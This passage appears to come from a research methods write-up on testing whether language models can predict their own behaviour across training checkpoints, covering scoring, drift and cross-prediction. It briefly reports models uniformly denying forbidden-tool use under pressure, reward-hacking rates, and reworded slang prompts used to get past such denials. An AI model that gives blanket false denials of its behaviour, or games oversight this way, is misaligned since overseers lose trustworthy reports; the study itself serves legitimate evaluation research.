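In tests on three frontier models, each model saw the exact test questions and predicted its own behaviour. Turning reasoning on changed the correlation by −0.03 for Claude Sonnet 5, +0.06 for GPT-5.5 and +0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the models instead predicted what AI agents in general would do, the changes were −0.05, +0.26 and +0.28. Reasoning seems to have helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek work through the questions, but there is no sign that it improved their self-knowledge in particular.

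Turning reasoning on or off can also change whether the model answers at all. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 5 refused a question about its behaviour on PropensityBench, which tests whether models use forbidden tools under pressure, but it answered the same question with reasoning on. If reasoning were off at one checkpoint and on at a later one, an experimenter could easily mistake the model's new willingness to answer for a new ability to predict its own behaviour.

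### Refusal and denial

A refusal leaves a gap in the data, but a denial is harder to notice because it is a valid answer. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models how often they would use a forbidden tool in PropensityBench, every model gave the same denial for every scenario. Counting invalid answers would not have revealed that these answers contained no information about which scenarios were riskier.

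Six of the models gave the same denial when asked about themselves or one another by name. But when asked about capable AI agents in general, the models gave answers that varied between scenarios and had an average correlation of 0.26 with their own measured behaviour. They evidently had some general knowledge of which scenarios were riskier for AI agents but did not use it when a question named a particular model. Since this knowledge was not about themselves, the denial does not show that they were hiding self-knowledge.

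Attempts to get around the denial mostly failed. In one, the model gave only the number of behaviours on a list that it would engage in, and the experimenters compared its answers for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour. The average correlation with measured behaviour was 0.00 over four evaluations. In another, the question used slang and added that models do this all the time. With this wording, Llama 4 Maverick reported some tool misuse in 9 of 23 conditions, with a correlation of 0.47, but other models produced only denial or noise. A prompt that overcomes denial at one checkpoint may also fail at the next.

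Adding more explanation to the prompt could make the self-prediction worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward-hacking rate of 75%, but its prediction fell to 0% when the prompt explained that reward hacking meant picking a wrong answer for points. A small edit to the prompt halfway through a training run could therefore change the prediction more than the training itself does.

It also helps to ask each checkpoint about AI agents in general. If a later checkpoint answers 0% to every question about itself but still gives varied answers about AI agents, training has probably changed how the model talks about itself. If both sets of answers become constant, the model may have lost the relevant knowledge or learned to avoid the topic.

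*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) studied another kind of denial in 115 models, with about 40 conversations per model. Each conversation began with a question about which creative writing prompt the model would choose "purely for your own enjoyment". The model then responded to its chosen prompt, described the quality of its thinking while writing, and rated it on 16 scales.

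The rate at which models denied having preferences was 11.4% in first replies and 18.0% in the final survey. Individual models varied far more. Kimi-K2.5's rate rose from 2.5% to 100%, while seven other models denied having preferences often at first but much less in the survey. OLMo-2, an earlier generation of the model family that many checkpoint studies use, had denial rates between 82% and 87%.

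The data do not establish that training causes the denial, as DeTure claims, or that the survey's structured format triggers it more strongly, as DeTure suggests. DeTure did not compare any model before and after training, and inferred the role of training partly from the similar denial rates of models from the same developer, which have much else in common. The survey differs from the first question in subject and position in the conversation as well as in format. Language models assigned the labels, and humans checked a sample.

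DeTure acknowledges that there is also no ground truth, so a model that denies having experiences may be right. The study still gives good reason to keep the order of questions and the preceding conversation fixed. A researcher could test the claim about training directly by putting the same questions to OLMo's public checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training.

### Scoring missing answers

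In this invented example, two checkpoints receive the same 1,000 hypothetical questions. An answer is valid if the scoring program can parse it as one of the permitted predictions.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | +35 points |
| Correct among valid answers | 420 of 600 (70%) | 665 of 950 (70%) | None |
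| Correct among all questions | 42.0% | 66.5% | +24.5 points |
| Possible range if every question had a valid answer | 42.0% to 82.0% | 66.5% to 71.5% | Unknown |

Accuracy over all questions equals the share of answers that are valid multiplied by the accuracy among valid answers. This is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 for the early checkpoint and 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 for the late one. The gain of 24.5 points comes entirely from the larger share of valid answers.

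However, the flat 70% does not prove that self-prediction stayed the same, because the late checkpoint answered 350 additional questions. If it got 450 of the original 600 right and 215 of the new 350, its accuracy on the questions that both checkpoints answered rose from 70% to 75%. If it got 390 and 275 right instead, that accuracy fell to 65%. Both cases total 665 correct answers, so the experimenter should also report accuracy on the shared questions.

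The last row shows how much the early checkpoint's accuracy could vary depending on the 400 missing predictions. It would be 42% if they were all wrong and 82% if they were all right. The late checkpoint's range lies entirely within this range.

A similar problem affects the best-known evidence that models predict themselves poorly until they are trained to. Binder and colleagues found that, before fine-tuning, their models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy on held-out tasks from 32.6% to 49.4%. But before fine-tuning, the models refused about half of the hypothetical questions, and each refusal counted as a wrong prediction. After fine-tuning, they answered almost all of the questions.

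If GPT-4o refused exactly half of the questions, it was right on about 65% of those it answered, which is higher than its score after training. This estimate is rough, because the one-half figure is for the untrained models as a group and the questions GPT-4o answered may have been easier. Still, part of its gain from training could come from refusing less often. This does not undermine the comparisons between fine-tuned models, which are Binder and colleagues' main evidence for introspection.

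Each checkpoint's results should therefore include separate counts of refusals, answers in the wrong format, and valid answers, along with the share of valid answers that are identical, which will show whether the checkpoint always gives the same denial. They should also include a separate count of refusals of the object-level question. Binder and colleagues exclude those items because there is no behaviour to predict, but this means that a checkpoint that refuses more often is tested on a different set of items.

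### Prompting the checkpoint or fine-tuning a copy

Prompting a checkpoint as it stands measures what it will say about itself. This is the right test of whether users can rely on its statements. But a low score may mean that the checkpoint lacks self-knowledge, misunderstands the question, will not answer or cannot keep to the format. The score may rise between two checkpoints because any of these problems has lessened.

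The alternative is to fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint to predict its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues train the model on about 30,000 hypothetical questions, each paired with the correct property of the model's own answer, and go through the data only once to limit memorisation.

Fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint on self-prediction removes most refusals and format errors, but the copy's score then measures how easily the checkpoint can learn to predict itself. A high score does not show that the original checkpoint could already do so, because the fine-tuning may have taught the copy to treat the hypothetical question as the object-level question with one extra step. Fine-tuning also changes the copy's behaviour, so the experimenter has to measure that behaviour again.

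Prompting a checkpoint and fine-tuning a copy of it can give very different results. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated this training, Qwen3-30B started 28 points behind DeepSeek-V4-Flash in predicting single answers and finished about 1 point behind. If these had been two checkpoints from one run, prompting would have shown a large difference in self-prediction, while fine-tuned copies would have shown almost none.

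For a fair comparison, every copy needs the same prompts, number of examples and training settings, with answers taken from its own checkpoint's behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained only on prompts that the model had not refused, so the amount of data differed between models. In a checkpoint series, this would leave a checkpoint that refuses more often with fewer examples, especially on sensitive topics. The amount stays equal if every copy is trained only on prompts that no checkpoint refused. Since one learning rate may suit some checkpoints better than others, a second rate is worth trying on a few of them.

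Fine-tuning a fresh copy at each checkpoint might take more compute than fine-tuning one early copy and continuing the main training run from there, but it avoids confusing the loss of the fine-tuned skill with an effect of the main run. Binder and colleagues noticed that models lost their ability to predict themselves after further fine-tuning on more than about 1,000 ordinary answers from another model.

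A second copy, trained only on the format, can help separate the two skills. Binder and colleagues made one by fine-tuning GPT-4o on similar tasks with examples in every prompt, so it could learn the tasks without introspection. They tested it on Predict Tokens, which resembles self-prediction and comes from a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their situation. The original GPT-4o and the format-trained copy both scored 0.26, while the copy trained on self-prediction scored 0.41, so practice with the format alone does not explain the gain on that task.

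If compute allows, a study should report both the prompted score and the score of the fine-tuned copy at every checkpoint. If only the prompted score rises, the checkpoint has probably become more likely to answer or better at following the format. If only the fine-tuned score rises, self-prediction has become easier to train in, but the checkpoint does not yet do it when prompted. A study with less compute can prompt every checkpoint and fine-tune copies of only the first, middle and last.

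### What to log and hold fixed

The settings below should be the same for every checkpoint, and for the hypothetical and object-level questions, unless the experimenter changes one on purpose. Blandfort and Pawar, for example, asked for predictions at temperature 0 but sampled behaviour repeatedly, at temperature 0.7 in the airline tests. They argue that this may shift the level of the predictions but does little harm to correlations between conditions.

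| Setting | What to record | How it can distort the score |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and adapters | The exact checkpoint and any adapter (a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds) | If the adapter fails to load, the experimenter tests the original checkpoint and not the copy |
| Prompt | The full text the model receives, including the system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation) and template markers | A system prompt about honesty or safety can change the rate of denial |
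| Tools and memory | Whether each is on, and what it contains | The model could run the object-level question or look up its past answers |
| Decoding | Temperature, number of samples, length limit and stopping rule | A short length limit can cut off the reasoning before the answer |
| Numerical precision | The number format of the weights and activations, the software and the hardware | Rounding can change the top answer when two options are almost equally probable |
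| Scoring | The version of the scoring program and of any model that acts as a judge | A more lenient program accepts more answers as valid |

Models behind a commercial interface need extra care because the provider may change how it runs them. Blandfort and Pawar record the provider's exact name for each model and the dates of their queries, and they compare each fine-tuned model with its original on the same service. Their software also labels every result with the model and its reasoning setting, and skips any prediction whose label does not match the label on the measured behaviour.

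At the end of the study, the experimenter should run the first checkpoint again with the logged settings. Its weights have not changed, so if its score has moved by more than sampling noise, something in the test has changed.

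## Measuring the behaviour again at every checkpoint

The experimenter needs to check each checkpoint's predictions against re-elicited behaviour, which is measured by running the object-level questions again on that checkpoint. Training changes behaviour, so a checkpoint scored against records from the start of the training run could earn a high score by describing an earlier model. The old records are still useful for comparison. Running the object-level questions can take far more compute than asking for predictions. In the τ² tests, for instance, Blandfort and Pawar measured each rate over eight episodes of up to 40 steps.

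### Two scores for the same predictions

Let A(s,t) be the accuracy of checkpoint s's predictions against checkpoint t's behaviour, which equals S(s,t) when the score is accuracy. For the current checkpoint t, the score to report is A(t,t), because its users want to know whether its statements match what it does now. A(t,0) is the accuracy of the same predictions against the behaviour of checkpoint 0, the model at the start of the run. If A(t,0) is higher than A(t,t), the self-description is stale.

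Both scores use one set of predictions, so refusals and format errors in the predictions lower them equally. They can differ only on items where the behaviour has changed:

A(t,t) − A(t,0) = d × (a_new − a_old)

Here d is the share of items on which behaviour changed. On those items, a_new is the share of predictions that match the new behaviour, and a_old is the share that match the old.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 items have changed since checkpoint 0, and that the current checkpoint's predictions come out as follows.

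| Items | Number | Match current behaviour | Match checkpoint 0's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 900 | 810 (90%) | 810 (90%) |
| Changed | 100 | 10 (10%) | 75 (75%) |
| All | 1,000 | 820 (82%) | 885 (88.5%) |

Despite an overall accuracy of 82%, the model fails almost completely on the behaviour that training changed. The formula gives 0.10 × (0.10 − 0.75) = −0.065, which is the 6.5-point difference between the two totals. A model with accurate self-knowledge and a model that has memorised an old description would give the same answers on the unchanged items, so only the changed items can distinguish them. Accuracy on the changed items therefore needs to be reported separately.

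In this example, the predictions for 15 of the changed items match neither behaviour. That can happen only when the property has more than two possible values. If the answer must be "even" or "odd", every prediction that misses the new behaviour matches the old one, so a model that guesses at random will match each about half the time. For properties with many values, the experimenter should report the shares of predictions that match the new behaviour, the old behaviour and neither.

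Changed items may also be harder to predict. If checkpoint 0 gave two answers almost equal probability, a small change in the weights can change which one is more likely, and even a model with good self-knowledge may get such an item wrong. It is fairer to compare the changed items with unchanged items for which checkpoint 0's top two answers were about as close in probability.

Once the experimenter has recorded every checkpoint's behaviour, they can compute A(t,u) for each earlier checkpoint u without running any model again. If checkpoint 5's predictions fit checkpoint 3's behaviour best, checkpoint 5's self-description may date from around checkpoint 3. Checkpoint 3's behaviour may instead be easier for any predictor to predict, and having other models predict it too can help rule this out.

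### How to measure it

The procedure at each checkpoint has five steps:

1. Put every object-level question to the checkpoint in a fresh conversation that contains neither the hypothetical question nor the prediction. A model that can see its own prediction may simply act in line with it.
2. Take several samples per item and keep them all. To measure whole distributions of answers, Binder and colleagues took 20 samples at temperature 1 for each of 1,000 prompts.
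3. Sample checkpoint 0 a second time and count how many items seem to have changed between the two sets. This shows how much apparent change comes from sampling alone.
4. Use half of the samples to sort items into changed and unchanged, and the other half to score the predictions.
5. Estimate the noise ceiling, then report A(t,t), A(t,0) and the separate scores for changed and unchanged items.

The third step matters because random sampling can look like behavioural drift. If a model continues a number sequence with an even number 60% of the time, two single samples will disagree in 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of cases, even if the weights are identical. Splitting the samples in the fourth step prevents a related error, in which one unusual answer both puts an item in the changed group and counts against the prediction.

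Sampling at temperature 0 removes most of this noise, but the answer stays the same when the probability of "even" rises from 55% to 95% and changes when it falls from 51% to 49%. Repeated samples at a higher temperature show the size of both shifts.

When a predictor names one answer per item, the noise ceiling is the share of samples that give the most common answer, averaged over items. If the ceiling is 80% at checkpoint 0 and 95% at a later checkpoint, a perfect predictor's accuracy on random samples would rise by 15 points just because the model has become more consistent. To avoid overstating the ceiling, the experimenter can find the most common answer in one half of the samples and count how often it occurs in the other. Repeating this over many random splits, or over bootstrap resamples of the items, shows how uncertain the ceiling is.

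For rates, Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling by parametric bootstrap, which simulates repeat measurements. They treat each measured rate as the probability of an event and draw as many simulated outcomes as there were real ones. They do this twice for every condition, correlate the two simulated sets of rates, and average the correlation over 300 repetitions. This average is the measurement's reliability. The ceiling is its square root, because both simulated sets contain noise, whereas a perfect predictor's correlation is lowered by noise only in the measured rates. A reliability of 0.64 gives a ceiling of 0.80, so a self-prediction correlation of 0.40 is half the ceiling.

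A plain version of this bootstrap sets the ceiling too high, because the measured rates already contain noise before the simulation adds more. If the true variance between conditions and the sampling variance are both 1, the real reliability is 1/2. The simulation starts from measured rates with a variance of 2 and adds another 1, so its two sets correlate at 2/3, and the ceiling comes out at 0.82 instead of 0.71. The error is tiny when the ceiling is close to 1, but it matters when there are few samples. Correlating the rates from two halves of the real samples avoids this error. That correlation, r, must be adjusted to 2r/(1 + r), because each half has only half the samples.

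Blandfort and Pawar drop a combination of model and evaluation if its reliability is below 0.5 or if it has fewer than three usable conditions. On the test conditions, they dropped five combinations on DiscrimEval and one on τ² transfer for low reliability, as well as those in which the behaviour never occurred. An earlier version of their rule used the lower end of the ceiling's confidence interval, which excluded well-measured combinations because they had few conditions.

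The ceiling needs a new estimate at every checkpoint because it depends on how much the behaviour varies. Suppose a model's true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and after more training they average 5% with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 20 samples per condition, the ceiling falls from about 0.89 to about 0.73. The correlation between predicted and measured rates would fall too, even if the model predicted its true rates just as well as before.

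Behaviours that the training did not target are also worth measuring. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public repository, many of them trained for purposes unrelated to safety. They gave each model and its base model 1,523 safety-related prompts, and had a language model score every response from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. They defined the behavioural shift in each category, such as cyber-attacks or violence, as the difference between the two models' average scores. They then used this shift as the correct answer when training an added module to describe how a model had changed.

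The descriptions generalised to fine-tuned models and safety categories that were not in the module's training data. But the module was trained across many models and helps produce the descriptions, so these results do not show how a checkpoint would describe itself without it. The results also show why re-measurement must cover more than the behaviour the training was meant to change, since fine-tuning can shift behaviours that its data does not mention.

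### Changing a model's behaviour on purpose

Binder and colleagues tested whether deliberately changing a model's behaviour changes its self-predictions to match. They took a GPT-4o already trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to object-level questions, none of which asked for a self-prediction. In one illustration, the model continued the list "France, Japan, Portugal" with "Somalia" before this fine-tuning and "China" afterwards. The correct prediction for the second character of its answer therefore changed from "o" to "h".

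The test included only prompts that were not in the fine-tuning data and on which the model's answer had changed. GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The result was similar for GPT-4 but weak for GPT-3.5. GPT-4o's result also held on a test set balanced so that always guessing the most common answer would score the same before and after the change.

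The predictions only partly followed the change. If the property differed between the old and new answers on every prompt, no prediction could match both, and about 43% matched neither. Before the change, the model's accuracy on held-out tasks was 49.4%, but that figure covers all items, and the changed ones may have been harder.

Binder and colleagues regard this as indirect evidence of introspection, because another model trained on the same 1,000 answers would be unlikely to change in the same way on new prompts. They did not test such a model in this experiment. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers could also have made Claude-like words more likely in general, which would move the predictions and the behaviour in the same direction without any self-simulation. One could check this by comparing the predictions with Claude's answers to the changed prompts. If the predictions matched Claude's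 answers better than those of the fine-tuned GPT-4o, imitation would be the more likely explanation.

Early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce the forgetting that occurs when this fine-tuning uses more answers. In a series of checkpoints, this forgetting lowers both A(t,t) and A(t,0), whereas a stale self-description lowers A(t,t) but leaves A(t,0) high.

### Training on self-prediction moves the target

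Blandfort and Pawar measured how much self-prediction training changed the acquiescence gaps of four models. A model's acquiescence gap is how much more often it endorses a behaviour when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. They chose this measure because it varies more across models than the rate of agreement does. They recorded each model's behaviour, fine-tuned the model to predict it from example questions, and then tested the model on 40 categories of questions left out of the training data.

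The table below lists the models from most to least drift and gives correlations instead of accuracies. Checkpoint 0 is the original model and checkpoint 1 is the fine-tuned one, so the third column corresponds to A(1,0) and the fourth to A(1,1).

| Model | Behavioural drift | Fine-tuned model against the training target | Fine-tuned model against its re-elicited behaviour | Original model against its own behaviour |
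|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.269 | +0.736 | +0.934 | +0.463 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | +0.949 | +0.851 | +0.762 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.051 | +0.942 | +0.949 | +0.761 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.042 | +0.713 | +0.719 | −0.173 |

Llama changed the most, and its predictions fitted its new behaviour much better than the behaviour it had been trained to predict. Scoring it against the training records would have underestimated its self-prediction correlation by about 0.20. The true gap may be larger, because Blandfort and Pawar measured Llama's new behaviour on a subsample of only 100 items, and the extra noise lowers the correlation. They write that the fine-tuned Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but these two scores do not suggest that.

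Qwen's predictions correlated at 0.949 with its old behaviour but only 0.851 with its new behaviour, so scoring them against the old records would have overstated its self-knowledge. Gemma's behaviour changed little, and its two scores are almost the same. DeepSeek's behaviour changed even less, but both of its scores are only about 0.7, so low drift makes the two scores agree without making them high.

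Blandfort and Pawar describe this as a fixed-point problem. Write one round of training as

G(M) = finetune(M₀, behaviour(M)),

where M₀ is the original model and M is the model whose behaviour provides the labels. The first round uses M₀'s own behaviour and produces M₁, which may behave differently. A second round would start again from M₀ but use M₁'s behaviour as labels. A fixed point is a model M\* for which G(M\*) = M\*, so that the behaviour it learned to describe is also the behaviour it has. Gemma came close after one round. The published results cover only one round, so they do not show whether repeated rounds would bring Llama or Qwen to a fixed point.

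Measuring behaviour again at every checkpoint establishes which model the predictions describe, but not why they match its behaviour. For example, fine-tuning can make a model behave more like other models, which would make its behaviour easier for anyone to predict.

### Explanations that keep up with the model

The Qwen2.5-72B result is what one would expect if training on fixed labels only taught a model to repeat them. But when Guo and colleagues trained models on fixed explanations of their original behaviour, they found that the models' own explanations often came to fit their current behaviour better than their original behaviour. They call this introspective coupling, which in the notation used here means that A(t,t) is higher than A(t,0).

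The model has to explain how its answer would change without a cue, such as the line "Hint: A" in a multiple-choice question. If Qwen3-8B answers A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation is that the response would change to B. An explanation counts as correct only if it gets both parts right: whether the answer would change and what it would be without the cue. The training objective is

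L(M) = E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))].

The first term trains the model M to give the explanation e in response to the question q. The second term, the behavioural regulariser, penalises M when its probabilities for answers y to ordinary prompts x move away from those of the original model, M₀. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the main experiments compare λ = 1 with λ = 0, which removes it.

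Even with the penalty, the models' behaviour changed somewhat. Guo and colleagues then looked at the disputed items, where the old and new behaviour needed different explanations.

| Task | Cue | Behaviour | Disputed items on which the explanation sided with current behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint-MMLU | A suggested answer | Answer to an exam question | 79% |
| AITA | A system prompt that frames a personal story from Reddit | Verdict on whether the writer is at fault | 82% |
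| Refusal | A system prompt that gives the user a role, such as a sex-education teacher | Refusing or complying | 63% |

The explanations matched current behaviour on about 88% of all held-out Hint-MMLU items and original behaviour on 78.5%. The result also held on Hint-MMLU for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b, and smaller and larger Qwen3 models. The lower figure for refusal may be partly due to noisier labels, since a language model judged whether each free-form response was a refusal. If old and new behaviour differed only because of noise, a prediction would be equally likely to match either.

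Without the regulariser, the pattern reversed, and the explanations fitted the original behaviour better than the current behaviour. Guo and colleagues recorded both runs at every training batch. Without regularisation, behaviour moved sharply away from the original within the first 1,000 steps, almost entirely in the answers to prompts that included the cue. The share of items on which the model kept its original answers both with and without the cue fell to about 54%, and the explanations did not keep up with the new behaviour. With regularisation, this share settled at about 86%. The explanations' match with original behaviour and their match with current behaviour stayed close, but the match with current behaviour gradually became the higher of the two.

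### How closely the labels must match

Guo and colleagues suspected that the explanations track the model's changing behaviour only if the training labels remain mostly true of the model. They first varied the regulariser's strength, λ. Coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005, and the model's behaviour began to stay much closer to the original around the same value.

That result does not separate the effect of closeness to the original model from the effect of agreement with the labels. In a second experiment, they rewrote the labels at every training step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong at random. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels were right. At 60% or below, the explanations fitted neither the current nor the original behaviour well. The model's behaviour matched the original on about half of the items throughout,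 so agreement with the labels mattered more than closeness to the original model. However, the correct labels came from the model's current behaviour, so the experiment tests how much label noise is possible before coupling fails and is not another example of a model going beyond outdated labels.

In a third experiment, they replaced some or all of Qwen's labels with explanations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's behaviour, while the regulariser held Qwen to its original answers. Qwen's explanations still fit its own current behaviour best, even when every label came from Llama, but their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

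This is hard to reconcile with a general threshold of 70%. The two original models' correct explanations agreed on only 53% of items, and the trained Qwen's behaviour matched Llama's on about 55%. Llama's labels are wrong about Qwen in systematic ways, which may do less harm than random errors. The relabelling experiment also used five times the usual learning rate, because noisy labels did too little damage at the lower rate. The 70% threshold is therefore best read as a result for one model, one task and one training setup.

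### Other training at the same time

In normal post-training, a model learns from many kinds of data at once. Guo and colleagues therefore mixed explanation training data with data that changed the model's behaviour but contained no explanations.

One test used invented science questions, about things such as "sorvian crystal" specimens, for which the model had no existing answers. The model learned answers to one set of these questions, and its explanation training came only from Hint-MMLU. It then explained its behaviour with 90.5% accuracy on the learned set and 79.8% on a new set of invented questions. A second model, given the explanation training but not the invented questions, explained the first model's behaviour only at chance.

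The second figure is less impressive than it looks in one respect, because the model usually followed the hint on new nonsense questions, so "the answer would change" was correct about 75% of the time. Saying what it would answer without the hint was harder, and those answers were spread almost evenly over the four options.

The other tests used more realistic data:

- Hint-MMLU with real conversations between users and chatbots
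- Hint-MMLU with warm, empathetic replies, a style that makes models more sycophantic
- Refusal with general web text
- Refusal with harmful requests and blunt refusals

The extra data changed the model's behaviour in all four cases, and its explanations still fitted its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. They also fitted its current behaviour better than explanations from a model with only the explanation training did. This matters for checkpoint studies because the explanations reflected changes that their labels did not describe. After the combined training, most scores on general ability tests changed by no more than about two points for the two models checked, but the model trained on refusal and web text lost about five points on grade-school mathematics and almost seven on a test of truthfulness.

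### An easier target, or better self-knowledge?

A(t,t) could exceed A(t,0) because the new behaviour is easier to explain. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the behaviour and explanations of the already trained model. This separate explainer was right about the trained model 78.5% of the time, the same as the trained model's accuracy about the original, so the new behaviour was no easier to learn. The trained model was about 10 points more accurate about itself than the separate explainer was.

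The trained model did well both on items where removing the hint changed the answer and on items where it did not, so it was not giving one stock answer every time. Activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into another, also suggested that the model's behaviour and explanations had come to rely on some of the same internal computation.

The separate explainer is a good control for the possibility that the target model became easier to explain. It is a limited test of privileged self-access, because it is only one outside model, has the same size and origin as the target, and was tested only against the finished model. Its own behaviour also drifted during training, and its explanations came to fit that behaviour better than the target's.

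### Counter-evidence and limits

The learning-rate results go against the idea that coupling depends on the labels staying true of the model. Guo and colleagues tried six rates on Hint-MMLU. At the lowest, the explanations fit current behaviour no better than original behaviour. As the rate rose, the model moved further from the behaviour the labels described, which should have weakened the coupling, but the gap in favour of current behaviour grew. Both scores fell, but the match with original behaviour fell faster. Guo and colleagues leave this as an open problem. Because a wide gap between A(t,t) and A(t,0) can accompany worse explanations overall, the experimenter should report both scores, not just the difference.

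The rank of the fine-tuning adapter, which determines how many extra weights it has, also mattered. Up to rank 80, Qwen3-8B's explanations fitted its current behaviour no better than its original behaviour, and sometimes slightly worse. At rank 96 they began to fit its current behaviour better, and this advantage grew up to rank 256, the largest rank tested. Behaviour drifted at every rank, so a lack of drift cannot explain why the smaller adapters showed no advantage.

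This is relevant to studies that fine-tune a copy of each checkpoint to predict its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues used rank 32 for their Llama models. Their task was different, so the threshold may not apply, but a copy trained with a small adapter could still describe the checkpoint it came from. A behavioural regulariser would help keep the copy's behaviour close to that checkpoint's.

The method also needs behaviour that varies, and refusal often varies too little. In the refusal data, removing the role so rarely turned compliance into refusal that the model never learned to predict those cases.

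Each model in the study learned to explain one kind of cue in one task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls such settings narrow because they involve one known feature of the prompt and one predefined behaviour. It trains models to predict the effects of many different edits to a prompt, and finds that the improvement carries over to hints, which are a narrow task. This does not show that training on hints alone would teach a model to explain other influences on its behaviour.

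The results also depend on explanation training. Before this training, Qwen3-8B got only 14% to 18% of explanations right on the three tasks, even with worked examples in the prompt. Most training runs don't include it, so these experiments give little reason to expect an ordinary checkpoint's self-description to stay accurate as its behaviour changes.

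## Comparing self-prediction with prediction by outsiders

A checkpoint that predicts its own re-elicited behaviour well may have no advantage over an outsider with the same information. The experimenter therefore tests for privileged self-access by keeping the measured behaviour fixed and varying the predictor.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents privileged access as a hypothesis. Under suitable elicitation, a model could use internal variables and intermediate computations that an outsider cannot reliably recover from its behaviour, and so interpret itself better than the outsider could. Relevant experiments have produced conflicting results, and they differ in which outsider they use and what information it receives.

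### Cross-prediction in both directions

The best-known evidence in favour is the cross-prediction experiment of Binder and colleagues. With Llama 3.1 70B as the target and GPT-4o as the outsider, it has four steps:

1. Fine-tune Llama on hypothetical questions paired with properties of its own answers. The result is M1.
2. Put the object-level questions to M1, because the fine-tuning has slightly changed its behaviour.
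3. Fine-tune GPT-4o on the same number and mix of hypothetical questions, with M1's behaviour as the correct answers. The result is M2.
4. Ask M1 and M2 to predict M1's behaviour on datasets that neither saw during fine-tuning.

The third step slightly favours the outsider, GPT-4o, because it learns from the same model it will have to predict, whereas Llama learned from its own behaviour before fine-tuning. Llama still predicted much more accurately (48.5% against 31.8%), even though GPT-4o is generally the more capable model.

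Llama might have predicted more accurately because the training settings happened to suit it better. Binder and colleagues therefore swapped the roles and had both models predict GPT-4o's behavior.

| Predictor | Accuracy when predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy when predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

A simple model shows what the swap achieves. Suppose that accuracy is the sum of the predictor's skill, the predictability of the target, and a bonus, b, when predictor and target are the same model. Adding the two self-predictions and subtracting the two cross-predictions cancels skill and predictability:

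2b = (48.5 + 49.4) − (31.8 + 36.6) = 29.5

The bonus is therefore about 15 percentage points. Real accuracies may not add up exactly, but neither Llama's skill nor the difficulty of predicting GPT-4o can explain why each model did best when predicting itself.

The pattern also held for GPT-4, although Binder and colleagues trained it to predict only some of the other models because of the cost. GPT-3.5 predicted itself only 0.8 points better than outsiders did on new datasets, and no better than they did on new prompts from the datasets used in training.

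The outsiders' lower accuracy does not seem to be due to a lack of training examples. When Binder and colleagues varied the number from 1,000 to 30,000, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Its accuracy at predicting GPT-4 levelled off at 36.2%, compared with 49.6% when GPT-4 predicted itself. The 35.2% is higher than the 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama in the main comparison, but Llama's accuracy at predicting itself is at least 13 points above either figure.

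Another possibility is that each model already knew facts about itself before the experiment. Binder and colleagues tested the models before fine-tuning, and only GPT-4o beat the baseline of guessing the most common answer, by a small margin. However, the models often refused to answer in these tests, and the refusals counted as errors, which makes the results less conclusive.

The results for whole distributions are harder to explain by prior knowledge or training data. On sequences of animals, Llama's average gap after self-prediction training was 8.7, compared with 21.3 for an outsider trained on Llama's behaviour. Both had learned from Llama's single most likely answer to each prompt, so the training data did not contain the probabilities of the alternatives. Llama clearly outperformed the outsider at predicting the first word and second character of its answer, but not at predicting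 its ethical stance or whether its choice fell within a given set of options.

### An outsider addressed as "you"

GPT-4o was cross-trained to answer questions such as "What is the second character of your output?" with the second character of Llama's output. Binder and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and expect tens of thousands of training examples to outweigh the misleading "your". They mention early experiments that support this view, but they did not run the full comparison with the other model's name in the question.

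An outsider addressed as "you" may predict its own behaviour instead of the target model's. Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest this can happen even when the question names another model. They showed six models the exact exam questions from their Capability evaluation and asked each one how a named model would score in every subject. The predictions correlated at 0.28 with the predicting model's own scores and at 0.21 with the named model's. Models seem to partly work out an exam question as they read it, so their own difficulty with it affects their forecast for any model.

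If the outsider in a cross-prediction experiment predicts its own behaviour instead of the target's, its accuracy would fall and the gap would widen, even though self-prediction had not improved. One remedy is to write "Model X" in every hypothetical question, for both the target and the outsider. Experimenters can also check whether the outsider's wrong predictions match its own behaviour more often than expected by chance.

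### Targets on which the advantage disappears

The advantage does not extend to every target. GPT-4o predicted Llama's response to "Are you sure?" at least as well as Llama did. *Would this change your answer?* reports a similar result for a wider range of prompt edits. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about their own behaviour and on claims about each other's. In both cases, the model trained on the other's behaviour did as well as the one trained on its own.

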